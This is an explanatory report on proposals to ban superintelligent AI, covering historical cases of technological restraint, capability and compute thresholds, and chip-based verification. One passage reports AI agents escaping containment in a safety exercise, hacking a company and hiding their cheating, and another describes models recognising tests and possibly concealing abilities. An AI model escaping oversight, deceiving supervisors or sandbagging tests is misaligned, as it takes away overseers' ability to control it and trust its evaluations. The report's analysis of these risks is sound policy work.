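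By October 2026 UNESCO's bioethics committee had called for a global moratorium, and the American policy of July 2026 had barred federal funding for creating mirror organisms. No binding international ban exists. Scientists agree on forbidding the organism itself but disagree about how much of the research leading up to it to forbid, as governments disagreed over cloned embryos. Some would stop at a mirror ribosome, according to WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026). A ribosome is the part of a cell that makes proteins, and a mirror version could also produce useful drugs that the body does not break down. Gérard Escher, an adviser quoted in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), prefers a few narrow red lines to a sweeping framework. An article in *The Straits Times* proposes increasing scrutiny in steps as research gets closer to a living organism.

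Mirror life meets nearly all of the seven conditions, so if restraint fails for mirror life, it will probably fail for AI. Success would be much weaker evidence that restraint can work for AI, because no company is making money from mirror bacteria.

### Were the technologies worth having?

Katja Grace, who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, has looked for counterexamples to the sceptical claim that people give up only what they do not want. The group's *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms that would not have fallen directly on them.

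AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* describes three such cases. Cooling the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere might be worth $1–10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth of that, but climate scientists and activists have blocked even small experiments. Safety rules have made nuclear power plants about ten times as expensive to build in the United States. Human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved thousands of lives, but no one ran one until several vaccines had been approved.

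Social norms, often backed by regulators, held these technologies back despite their large potential benefits. AI Impacts itself points out the main weakness in this evidence, which is that the benefits were spread across society. Pfizer would not necessarily have earned more by finishing its vaccine two months earlier, and nobody can charge the whole world for a cooler climate. "A small benefit forgone" should therefore mean a small benefit to whoever can build the technology, however much everyone else might gain.

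The sceptic can also confuse cause and effect. Builders normally learn to make a technology more cheaply as they make more of it. After about 1970, regulation and protest kept builders of nuclear plants from learning much, so the plants stayed expensive. Geoengineering lacks evidence of safety partly because opponents stopped the experiments that would have provided it. Early restraint can thus keep a technology unattractive. AI companies, by contrast, have used the revenue from each popular product to fund the next.

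Cosmos Institute quotes and questions an essay that takes the sceptical view much further, claiming that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever choices people make. If supporters of this claim can call any unbuilt technology unattractive after the fact, no case could refute them. To make the claim testable, they would have to say in advance which tempting technologies will be developed, and by when.

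### Picking the cases

Advocates of a moratorium naturally cite cases in which restraint worked, which can make restraint look more common than it was. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that the historical record can also make it look rarer, because people remember the weapons that arms control failed to stop and mostly forget the plans that nobody carried out. His examples include radiological "death dust", nuclear-powered aircraft, and Edward Teller's design for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Maas has since compiled a preliminary list of about 160 possible cases.

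Some of the examples of delayed or abandoned technologies are doubtful. One suggestion is that electric cars lost out in the early twentieth century because buyers thought petrol cars more masculine, but the poor batteries of the time are at least as good an explanation. A larger problem is that even a long list of such examples cannot show how often restraint works unless researchers also count the dangerous technologies that people built.

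Nuclear weapons programmes come closest to allowing a count of how often restraint succeeded. Maas estimates that states considered or began between 31 and 38 programmes and abandoned most of them. Ten states finished a bomb, including South Africa, which later dismantled its own, so roughly seven programmes in ten ended without one. That is a good record, but it would not be enough for a technology that needs only one builder to cause a catastrophe. AI Impacts similarly argues that two nuclear power plants are about twice as dangerous as one, whereas a single powerful AI system might endanger everyone.

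### How AI compares

The table has scores for nuclear weapons as they stood in 1946 because a list of conditions drawn only from successes could include some that were also present in failures. The scores are rough judgements.

| Condition | Human cloning, since 1997 | Biological weapons, 1972 | Nuclear weapons, 1946 | AI above human level, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small benefit forgone | Met: few people want a clone | Partly: the weapons worked, but the US had better ones | Not met: the bomb promised a decisive advantage | Not met: builders expect wealth and power |
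| Few capable actors | Partly: clinics are common, but few teams have cloned primates | Not met: many countries could grow the germs | Met: one state had the bomb and few could soon follow | Partly: few firms can train frontier models, but methods spread |
| Visible violations | Partly: a DNA test reveals a clone if someone orders one | Not met: vaccine plants can make weapons | Partly: others can detect a test, but not every factory | Partly: large data centres are visible, but their work is not |
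| Available substitutes | Met: IVF and donated eggs or sperm | Partly: only a few states had nuclear weapons | Not met: no other weapon compared | Partly: weaker AI has many uses but may not match a rival's stronger system |
| Early timing | Met: bans preceded the ability | Not met: arsenals already existed | Not met: one side had used the bomb and the other was building it | Partly: nobody has built it, but a large industry is trying |
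| Clear line | Met: transfer of a cloned embryo to a womb | Partly: legality depends on purpose | Partly: a bomb is obvious, but its fuel has civilian uses | Not met: no agreed definition or test |
| Moral revulsion | Met: nearly universal condemnation | Met: governments hide such work | Partly: horror competed with faith in deterrence | Partly: many people are uneasy, but firms pursue it openly |

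Adding up the scores would be misleading, because biological and nuclear weapons have the same totals, with one condition met, three partly met and three unmet, yet states agreed to ban only biological weapons. The two cases differed mainly in how much the powerful states thought they would be giving up, and on that condition AI resembles nuclear weapons.

Companies can sell AI directly to its users, so they can profit from it far more easily than anyone could profit from a cooler planet. AI Impacts cites Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI as evidence that firms expect to do so, and investment has grown enormously since. A moratorium would leave products below the threshold on sale, but investors are also paying for the more capable systems that would follow. Maas found that restraint was easier when a project was long and uncertain, with nothing profitable to sell before the end,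 whereas AI companies earn revenue from their products along the way.

The military incentive may be even stronger than it was for nuclear weapons. A country that can still retaliate after a surprise attack gains little from more bombs, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which better AI would stop being useful. AI knowledge is also more widely shared than nuclear knowledge was in the 1940s. Companies publish methods and employ researchers from many countries, and some release models that anyone can download.

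The best reason to think that AI could still be controlled is that a few governments could restrict the supply of advanced chips. Aguirre bases his case that stopping is feasible on the chip supply. Most advanced chips come from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print their finest features. Biological weapons have no comparable bottleneck. Restricting chips will become less effective as training methods improve, or if China learns to make the machines itself.

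Supporters also hope that the danger will unite rivals, since an uncontrollable AI would threaten the country that built it as well as everyone else. If leaders believed this, they could give up superintelligence out of self-interest, much as Nixon gave up biological weapons. But they may not believe it. Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a summary of another RAND report, gives three reasons why someone might still create a mirror organism: they reject the warnings, think they can control the risk, or want a weapon. All three are already common in AI. Zaidi and Dafoe add that the danger of AI accidents is more theoretical than that of a bomb, and can sound far-fetched.

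Grace thinks people give up on restraint too easily. In notes that share the title of her essay, *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Matuschak writes that she finds AI researchers extraordinarily ambitious about what they build but timid about slowing it down. Some of the scores could change with effort, since governments can agree on a definition and campaigners can strengthen a norm. The expected profits and military advantages are much harder to change, unless people come to believe that nobody could safely obtain them.

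### Jet engines in 1920

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, has compared banning superintelligence with banning jet engines in 1920. No jet aircraft flew until 1939, so regulators in 1920 would have been guessing at the dangers of a machine that nobody knew how to build. Engineers later made jets very safe by building and testing them and learning from failures. An early ban could have deprived the world of cheap long-distance travel without making anyone safer.

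Supporters of a moratorium can reply that a jet crash kills hundreds of people at most and leaves investigators to find the cause. Yudkowsky argued for a halt on the grounds that a failure with superintelligence would leave nobody to learn from it. The scientists who oppose mirror life reason the same way and are asking for restraint at least ten years before anyone could create it. If this reasoning is right, restraint has to begin before a working example exists. Acting early is also easier, because fewer people have money or careers at stake.

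LeCun's comparison is stronger as a warning about definitions. An official who tried to outlaw dangerous future engines in 1920 might have banned useful ones and missed the jet. Biologists can define a mirror bacterium exactly before anyone makes one, because its molecules are reversed, but nobody can yet define a superintelligence that precisely. A ban therefore has to rely on measures such as training compute or test performance, and either could catch harmless systems or miss dangerous ones.

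## Where to draw the capability line

A developer needs to know before starting a training run whether the finished system would be legal, and other governments need to be able to reach the same answer. Drafters have defined the threshold by how an AI compares with people, by the damage it could do, and by the amount of computation used to train it. The first two definitions are closer to what people fear but are hard to apply before training. Computation is easy to count but only loosely related to danger.

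### Better than which humans, and at what?

A threshold of "better than humans" doesn't specify which humans or how many tasks. Lord Tarassenko told the House of Lords in January 2026 that the best definition of superintelligence came from a Google DeepMind paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that roughly equals people across all kinds of tasks (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI Debate*, 2026). The paper grades AI on five levels, from doing about as well as an unskilled person to outperforming every human. The three levels between correspond to the median, the top 10 per cent and the top 1 per cent of skilled adults. Narrow systems are graded separately from general ones, so a chess program can reach the top level without counting as a superintelligence.

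The American bill is less precise, and its sponsors changed the wording within three weeks. In their early September summary, Sanders and Casar defined superintelligence as AI whose abilities "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The press release for the bill's introduction, reposted by Orlando Advocate, changed this to "exceeds" and "across most domains". *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the test in the bill itself as beating human performance in most domains or tasks, which matches the later wording.

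The change matters because a system that only equals people would have met the first definition but not the second. "A broad range" of tasks could also mean thirty out of a thousand, whereas "most" requires more than half. A court would still have to choose which list of tasks to use and decide whether "human" means an average adult or a leading expert.

The early summary also covered a system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" the forbidden abilities, but the later press release omits this phrase. Without it, a company that trained its model to refuse certain tasks might argue that the model was legal, even if an engineer could undo that training in an afternoon.

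Scher and colleagues set a much higher bar, defining superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The bar can be this high because their treaty relies mainly on limits that begin far lower. They want development to stop before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research.

In September 2026 President Trump announced that American government documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", saying that "artificial" made it sound fake. Common Dreams reported that he seemed unaware that the new term already had a specific meaning. If Washington uses it for all AI, negotiators will need another way to define what they are banning.

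### Defining superintelligence by the damage it could do

ControlAI's British draft defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police. This definition doesn't compare AI with people. The American bill does, but it has a similar alternative test that covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The sponsors narrowed this part too. Their first summary included "undermining" the US government, which might describe an effective propaganda program, while the press release refers only to overthrowing it.

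An advantage of this kind of definition is that Britain could keep some superhuman AI. A system that proved theorems better than any mathematician but could not threaten a police force would remain legal there.

ControlAI's definition does not require general intelligence. A program that could only break into military networks could qualify if it were capable enough. The definition also doesn't require the system to act on its own, so it might cover a powerful hacking tool operated by humans. By contrast, Sobel's earlier proposal, which ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes, covered systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability".

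Whether a system could overpower a state also depends on the state. A model that could defeat British cyber defences in 2026 might fail against better ones in 2030, and so become legal without having changed. The same model could count as a superintelligence in a small country but not in a large one. This would be awkward for a global treaty, which needs one line for every country.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

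In *Keep the Future Human*, the 2025 revision of his essay, Aguirre proposed forbidding systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, while allowing those with only one or two of these properties. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins is highly intelligent but narrow. A self-driving car acts by itself but only on roads. A chatbot that answers questions and then waits is general and fairly intelligent but not very autonomous.

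This line matches a common intuition that tools are acceptable and independent agents are not, but autonomy is easy to add. An engineer can write a short program, often called a scaffold, that repeatedly asks a chatbot for the next step towards a goal and carries it out. Aguirre made this point himself in his 2024 version. He estimated a 90 per cent chance that AI would match people in agency, meaning the pursuit of goals through planning, by combining techniques that already existed, and only a 5 per cent chance that it would need new ones. Anyone with a legal chatbot and a good scaffold might therefore end up with a forbidden system. Regulators would have to control how people use a model as well as who trains it.

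### Counting the operations

Training compute avoids most of these arguments because a developer can calculate it in advance. For a language model, a common rule of thumb is:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × adjustable numbers in the network × pieces of text it trains on

The training text is split into tokens, which are short words or parts of words. Training a network with 100 billion adjustable numbers on about 1.7 trillion tokens would take roughly 10²⁴ FLOP, the most that MIRI's treaty would allow.

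| Training compute (FLOP) | Limit or model |
|---|---|
| 10²² | Scher and colleagues: approval and monitoring begin |
| 10²⁴ | Scher and colleagues: training prohibited above this |
| 4 × 10²⁴ | DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model of January 2025 |
| 5 × 10²⁴ | gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model of August 2025 |
| 10²⁵ | Sanders–Casar bill: the halt on "advanced" AI begins, as Stan reports |
| 2 × 10²⁵ | GPT-4, released in March 2023 (estimate) |

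Another Senate bill, S. 2938, would apply to "advanced" systems that used more than 10²⁶ operations, according to a summary on Congress Docket. The highest of these limits is ten thousand times the lowest, partly because the drafters want different things. S. 2938 is mainly about testing advanced AI, while MIRI wants to stop advanced AI altogether. The drafters also have little evidence to guide them. Aguirre suggested that about 10²⁵ FLOP might mark the boundary between AI that competes with people and AI that surpasses them, because GPT-4 already matched typical humans at many tasks. Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous. They chose a low limit because setting it too high could be catastrophic.

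A compute threshold also needs rules for counting operations. Chips can do arithmetic at different levels of precision, and Aguirre notes that their speed can vary tenfold as a result. He proposes converting all counts to 16-bit operations. S. 2938 counts both integer and floating-point operations, so a developer could not avoid the threshold by switching from one to the other.

Building on an existing model also takes much less computation than starting from nothing. Aguirre mentions training the old model further and using it to teach a new one. If a law counted only the last stage, a company could cross the threshold in a series of small, legal steps, so the count has to include the earlier model's training. Also counting the computation the older model used to write examples for the new one would close the loophole, but it would require records that many developers do not have, especially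 if they downloaded the older model from someone else.

### Models already above the line

The American bill's halt would begin at about half the compute used to train GPT-4. A company passed that limit in 2023, so the limit cannot separate the frontier models of late 2026 from earlier ones.

The definitions based on human ability may also cover existing models. Aguirre's description of GPT-4 nearly fits the "match or exceed" wording of early September 2026, and the strongest models have improved greatly since GPT-4. A prosecutor could probably make a good case that one of them meets the final wording if "human" meant an average adult and the tasks were ones people do at a computer. The case would be much weaker if the model had to beat leading experts, or if "most domains" included running a company for a year.

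The American bill also lists characteristics that are easier to meet. Roll Call reports that Casar highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include being able to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify their own functions. Some existing models can clearly deceive. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face. Axios reported that they tried to hide their cheating while acknowledging to one another that they were disobeying their supervisors. Any chatbot that can play a bluffing game can deceive to some degree, so a regulator would have to set a minimum level of skill to avoid banning nearly all chatbots.

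*A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (Tom's Guide) explains that the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. But the new department could order the owner of a dangerous system to disconnect it from the internet, modify it or disable it. Companies also update their models constantly, so the halt would affect current products much more if an update counted as developing an advanced system.

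MIRI's proposal would exempt existing models, including DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, although both used more computation than its limit allows. This is partly for practical reasons, because anyone can download both models and no government could find and destroy every copy. But the exemption weakens the limit. The most capable legal system would be the best one that existed when the treaty took effect, however much computation it had used, so each year of delay would raise the level of capability allowed.

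The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues relies on stopping before anyone has trained a dangerous system. Otherwise, they warn, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. ControlAI's draft would already do both, since it makes operating a superintelligence a crime. If a court decided that an existing model met the draft's definition of superintelligence, its owner would have to switch it off.

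### How a fixed limit erodes

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the training compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, so a fixed compute limit would allow more capable AI every year.

Suppose the limit is L and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year. After t years, a training run of L operations achieves what L × gᵗ operations would have achieved at the start. The limit therefore permits a system that once needed C operations when:

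L × gᵗ = C, which gives t = ln(C/L) / ln(g)

If the limit is MIRI's 10²⁴ FLOP and a system needs 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP today, roughly the size of the largest training runs known in 2025, then C/L is 500 and its natural logarithm is 6.21. With a ratio of 100, the same formula gives the time until a run of 10²² FLOP, which MIRI would not monitor, could match a run of 10²⁴ FLOP today.

| Yearly gain in efficiency (g) | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP does the work of 5 × 10²⁶ | Years until 10²² FLOP does the work of 10²⁴ |
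|---|---|---|
| 1.2-fold | 34 | 25 |
| 3-fold | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| 6-fold | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| 60-fold | 1.5 | 1.1 |

Only the threefold rate comes from past measurements. The sixfold and sixtyfold rates are assumptions about what might happen if AI systems did much of the research. At the sixtyfold rate, one year would bring as much progress as 3.7 years at the historical rate.

DeepSeek-R1 suggests that the erosion is real. It came out less than two years after GPT-4 and outperforms it on most tests of mathematics and programming, with about a fifth of the training compute. At a threefold yearly gain, a fivefold saving should take about a year and a half. (The comparison flatters the training methods somewhat, because R1 also does more computation before it answers.)

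The dates in the table are rough. The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, who estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, though the true figure could be from about five to fourteen months. Over that range, a 500-fold saving would take between 3.7 and 10.5 years. Some improvements also help large training runs more than small ones, so a run capped at 10²⁴ FLOP might never match the largest models, or might do so later than the formula predicts.

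Algorithmic progress is also uneven. Ho and colleagues found that the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, reduced the computation needed about sevenfold, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Scher and colleagues worry more about such jumps than about the average rate, because governments would have time to notice steady progress and lower the limit. A completely different approach to AI might need so little computation that no practical limit would restrain it.

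Lowering the limit each year, as Yudkowsky wanted, would compensate for steady progress. To offset a threefold gain each year, MIRI's limit would have to fall from 10²⁴ to about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP within five years, less than half the amount at which monitoring now begins. The falling limit would outlaw many harmless models. Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that monitoring them would be feasible or desirable.

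### Why research comes into it

A ban on research is meant to reduce g. Efficiency improves because people think of better methods, test them in experiments and tell others what worked. If states stopped funding and publishing that work, fewer people would do it, and each would have to rediscover what others already knew. If the yearly gain fell from threefold to 1.2-fold, MIRI's limit would last about 34 years instead of 5.7 before allowing the equivalent of a 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP model (first row of the table).

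It is uncertain how well a ban on efficiency research would work, because no government has ever tried to stop progress in a branch of computer science. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, which counts in favour of a ban. Their treaty would also restrict medium-sized training runs to approved methods, so a company that secretly discovered a better one could not openly use it. But researchers could still improve efficiency by accident while working on permitted applications, and companies' existing unpublished methods could produce further gains after the ban if they leaked or a rival copied them.

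A research ban would do more to keep a compute limit effective than lowering the limit would. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, cutting the limit tenfold keeps it effective for only 2.1 more years.

### Computation after training

A limit on training computation does not count inference, the computation a model does when people use it. This mattered less when chatbots answered immediately. Since OpenAI introduced its o-series in 2024, developers have trained models to reason at length before answering. A user can also have a model try a problem a thousand times and keep the best attempt. Both methods improve results without more training.

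A network with 100 billion adjustable numbers does about 2 × 10¹¹ operations for each token it writes, so a million tokens of reasoning on one hard problem takes about 2 × 10¹⁷. It could work through about five million such problems before using as many operations as the 10²⁴ allowed for its training. An organisation with a large data centre could train a model within the limit and then spend far more computation on running it. Extra reasoning has diminishing returns, and nobody has shown that it could turn a weak model into a superintelligence. But it could help a moderately strong model do AI research, which would speed up the erosion of the limit.

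Aguirre's speed limit partly deals with this. He estimates that a model like GPT-4 needs between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶ operations per second to process text as fast as a person does. A cap near that level would stop a single network from processing text much faster than its supervisors, but a company could still run ten thousand networks side by side. A cap on the whole data centre would prevent that, but it would also limit how many customers an ordinary chatbot could serve.

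Scher and colleagues judged in November 2025 that their proposed agreement would probably be sufficient if states adopted it soon, but that methods relying on inference could make it less effective. Nearly a year has passed without an agreement, so the case for counting training alone is now weaker.

### What tests can establish

Compute is an imperfect guide, so regulators could instead test systems directly and forbid those that do too well, but they can only test a system once it exists. Developers can predict fairly accurately how a larger training run will reduce a model's average error, but they are much worse at predicting which abilities the model will gain. Aguirre thought it nearly certain that larger models would gain new abilities but hard to say which ones.

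Developers can test smaller versions first and pause a long training run at intervals to test the unfinished model. This helps if abilities improve gradually. The threshold has to be low enough that a model cannot pass one test and become dangerous before the next. If gains are less predictable, the threshold must be lower, and the rule will ban a larger number of harmless systems.

A test is better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. A model that breaks into a well-defended network clearly has the ability to do so. If it fails, the testers may have given it poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools, and a better scaffold might produce a different result a month later. A law that relies on tests therefore needs wording such as "can easily be modified to exhibit", so that it also covers models that don't show the ability when tested.

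Models can also recognise tests. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave language models a mix of test transcripts and records of real use, and asked which were which. The best models did far better than chance, though not as well as people. A model that recognises a test may not behave differently in it, but it could hide a dangerous ability if it had reason to. The better it was at deception, the less testers could trust a reassuring result. Testers can make their tasks more realistic or look inside the network for signs of concealment, but neither method is reliable enough to prove that an ability is absent.

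No one can safely test whether a system could disempower humanity, because the decisive evidence would be that it had done so. Tests have to measure lesser abilities, such as hacking or manipulation, as ControlAI's draft does with its precursor skills. The government could specify test methods and thresholds, but the results would be evidence, not conclusive proof, that a skill had improved. The legal standard would be whether an expert in testing AI would see a meaningful increase. A company therefore couldn't evade the law by training its model to score just under the threshold, but an honest company could pass every official test and still be prosecuted.

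Tests are therefore more useful for tightening a halt than for deciding when to start one. A bad result on a small model could justify a lower compute limit for everyone, but a good result would be a weak reason to raise it.

### Ord's alternatives

Ord has suggested two rules that do not need a fixed capability level. One limits how far AI may advance in a year, and the other caps how much AI systems may contribute to AI research.

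With a limit on the speed of AI progress, nobody has to guess where danger begins. Each year's systems would be only a little stronger than the last, so people could see what went wrong before going further. But AI would eventually cross any given level, so a speed limit is not a permanent ban. It also needs a measure of progress. Suppose governments let the largest training run double in size each year, which would allow a 500-fold increase in nine years. If efficiency also improved threefold a year, effective growth would be sixfold a year, and the same increase would take 3.5 years. Basing the limit on test scores would avoid this but bring back the problems with tests.

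A cap on AI's part in research would mainly prevent the faster rates of improvement in the table. People would still find better methods, at closer to the historical pace. It is hard to decide how much of the work an AI has done. A programmer may accept hundreds of suggestions from a model in a day and still choose what to build. ControlAI's draft relies on human approval of each stage. For the precursor skills, it disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but its clause on automated research has no such wording, so a laboratory might comply by paying someone to click "approve". A cap on the computation that AI researchers' own AI tools may use would be harder to evade, though it would not distinguish trivial help from a breakthrough.

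### A purpose or a number

The Biological Weapons Convention bans germs depending on why a state holds them. Scher and colleagues cite another treaty based on intention, the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, which prohibits lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. An army may still use a laser to measure distance, even if the laser could injure someone's eyes.

A rule based on peaceful purposes would work badly for superintelligence. Anthrax in a vaccine laboratory is much less dangerous than anthrax in a bomb because people control how it is used. Supporters of a moratorium fear that people could not control a superintelligence. If they are right, one built to cure cancer would be as dangerous as one built for war. The rule would have to forbid trying to create very capable general AI, whatever its intended use. But companies can usually describe their aim truthfully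 as something narrower, such as building a better programming assistant, even though the same training may make the model better at everything else.

A numerical threshold applies regardless of a developer's motives, and developers can plan for it. They can also exploit it. Under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, a company may stop at 9.9 × 10²³ and look for gains that the rule does not count. A broad rule based on purpose covers new methods without amendment, as the Biological Weapons Convention covered genetic engineering.

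Road traffic law shows one way to combine a numerical limit with a general ban. Many countries set a blood alcohol limit, which a police officer can check without asking what the driver intended, and also have an offence of dangerous driving, which applies even to drivers under the limit. A compute limit could work like the alcohol limit, backed by a general ban on trying to build superintelligence. MIRI's treaty is close to this design. Its Article I forbids superintelligence "by any means", and its numerical limits cover the method developers currently use.

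The combination works better within a country than between rivals. A national court can examine a company's emails and question its engineers before deciding what it was trying to build. The United States and China could not do that to each other. They would probably argue less over a numerical limit on computation, if each could find out how much the other was using.

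## How compliance could be checked

Governments could check compliance with a limit on computation by counting the chips used for it. Advanced AI chips are expensive, come from a few factories and use a great deal of electricity, so large numbers of them are hard to hide. MIRI's draft treaty relies mainly on counting chips. The treaty also limits research, which is much harder to check because it needs little equipment.

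In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide the hardware problem into three tasks: tracking new chips, finding existing ones, and ensuring that supervised chips do only permitted work. They expect that finding existing chips would fail first if small groups of chips became dangerous.

### From the factory to the data centre

The chain starts with ASML's chip-printing machines. Each is about the size of a bus, so inspectors could record its location and whether it is running. Under MIRI's treaty, parties could normally sell chips to one another, but they would need the consent of both the United States and China to sell chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues explain that the rule for equipment is stricter because AI chips last only a few years, whereas a factory could keep supplying a country with chips long after that country left the treaty.

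Inspectors could count chips as they leave the factory. TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, almost all of which comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. TSMC also dominates the packaging step that joins the memory to the processor. Each model of chip uses a fixed number of memory stacks, so inspectors could compare memory deliveries with the number of finished chips and look into any gap. China is building its own supply chain and would have to admit inspectors to it. The treaty would halt production at any factory whose output inspectors could not track.

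The treaty's technical body would then follow each chip to its destination. A seller would give at least 14 days' notice of a transfer and wait for approval, and inspectors could watch the delivery. Broken chips would count as working until the technical body certified their destruction. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a precedent for checks at a factory gate. It let American and Soviet inspectors monitor designated missile plants for thirteen years and weigh large vehicles as they left. A missile is easier to recognise than a chip, so inspectors at chip factories would probably have to go inside.

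The millions of chips already in use are harder to account for. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would have to register every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022 that now serves as a unit of measurement.) The register would list where the chips are, their types and serial numbers, and how they connect to one another. Governments would have to update it every 90 days and gather the chips into declared sites that inspectors could reach quickly. Large data centres could stay where they are, but owners of smaller groups might have to move their chips to a shared site and use them remotely, as cloud computing customers already do.

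Sales records would show where most chips went. Koopmanschap and Barten cite counts by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI found the buildings that house just 15 per cent of the total, though it looked only for large data centres and used public sources. Governments can demand records and would do better, but they would need to find almost every chip. If one in a thousand stayed hidden, the remaining 20,000 or so could reach MIRI's training limit in a day and a half, assuming they were as fast as H100s. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that smugglers had probably already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

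### How small a group of chips matters

An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so a realistic useful rate is about 4 × 10¹⁴. A training run at MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP then takes:

10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁹ chip-seconds ≈ 29,000 chip-days

A chip-day is one chip working for one day, so 1,000 chips would need 29 days and 16 chips would need about five years.

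| Number of H100s | Time to 10²² FLOP (approval needed above this) | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP (prohibited above this) | MIRI's target for finding every group this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 3 days | 9½ months | Day 100 |
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 9½ months | 79 years | Never |

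How small a group of chips governments need to monitor depends on how slow a hidden run must be for them to tolerate the risk. To make any hidden run take at least a year, they would have to find every group of about 80 chips or more. With MIRI's threshold of 16 chips, a hidden run would take at least five years on the figures above. Scher and colleagues estimate only two years, because they assume that a developer would use 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 does twice as fast, and would keep the chips busier. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so MIRI's threshold would affect very few private individuals.

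The last column of the table shows how hard the smallest groups of chips would be to find. The treaty's text requires a complete register within 120 days, but the accompanying timetable allows two years for groups of 16 to 100 chips.

Remote detection works only on much larger groups of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. Above that size, analysts can recognise a data centre by its cooling equipment, and electricity records and transmission lines help over a similar range. Satellites could miss a group of 4,000 chips, which could finish a prohibited run in about a week. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, which is unremarkable for a commercial building. To find groups of 4,000 chips or fewer, governments would depend mainly on sales records, informants and searches.

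The threshold would also have to fall as training methods improved. If training efficiency kept tripling each year, as it has historically, work that needs 16 chips today would need only one after about two and a half years, and no inspection agency could register every such chip.

### Checking what the chips do

Inspectors who know where the chips are must also check what the chips are being used for. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could finish a prohibited training run in seven hours, so monthly visits would be almost useless. MIRI's proposed treaty would require continuous checks, and Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors would at first need constant physical access. The International Atomic Energy Agency already monitors nuclear sites with more than 1,400 cameras, 400 other sensors and 23,000 seals.

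Inspectors could enforce the limit in part by allowing only slow connections between chips. With the methods of 2025, chips have to exchange far more data when training a model than when running a finished one, so the owner could still serve customers but could not easily train a large model. New training methods could weaken this check.

Where the treaty permits training, inspectors could test the operator's account of it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe methods that would work broadly like this:

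1. The operator declares the code and data, and saves copies of the unfinished network at intervals.
2. Inspectors choose a stretch between two saved copies and rerun it on a computer that both sides trust.
3. If the result does not match the next saved copy, the declaration is probably false or incomplete.
4. Sensors, such as electricity meters, give a separate estimate of how much work the chips have done, and the declared jobs have to add up to it.

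The fourth step would have to be very accurate, because 100,000 H100s can do about 10²⁶ operations in a month, and 1 per cent of that is enough for a complete run at MIRI's limit. Baker and colleagues list estimating work from power use among the unsolved problems. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that enters and leaves a cluster, which would give inspectors raw evidence to compare with the declarations, but the proposal does not deal with undeclared chips.

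If inspectors could not tell what a data centre was doing, the treaty would require the owner to switch it off. Inspectors would then only have to confirm that it stayed off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this a dependable fallback, but the owner would lose all the permitted uses of the chips.

### Which methods are ready

| Method | Readiness in 2026 | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
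| On-site inspection | Ready, but needs many people | Which chips are present and whether they are on | Sites nobody suspects |
| Satellites and power monitoring | Ready for large sites | Where the big data centres are | Sites below about 10 megawatts |
| Location-aware chips | Software is close; secure hardware needs years | Roughly where a chip is | What the chip is doing |
| Intelligence gathering | Already in use | Secret projects | Small or well-guarded projects |
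| Whistleblower programmes | Ready | Secret projects | Projects whose staff stay loyal |
| Matched destruction | Needs no new technology | That both sides have given up chips | Chips nobody declared |

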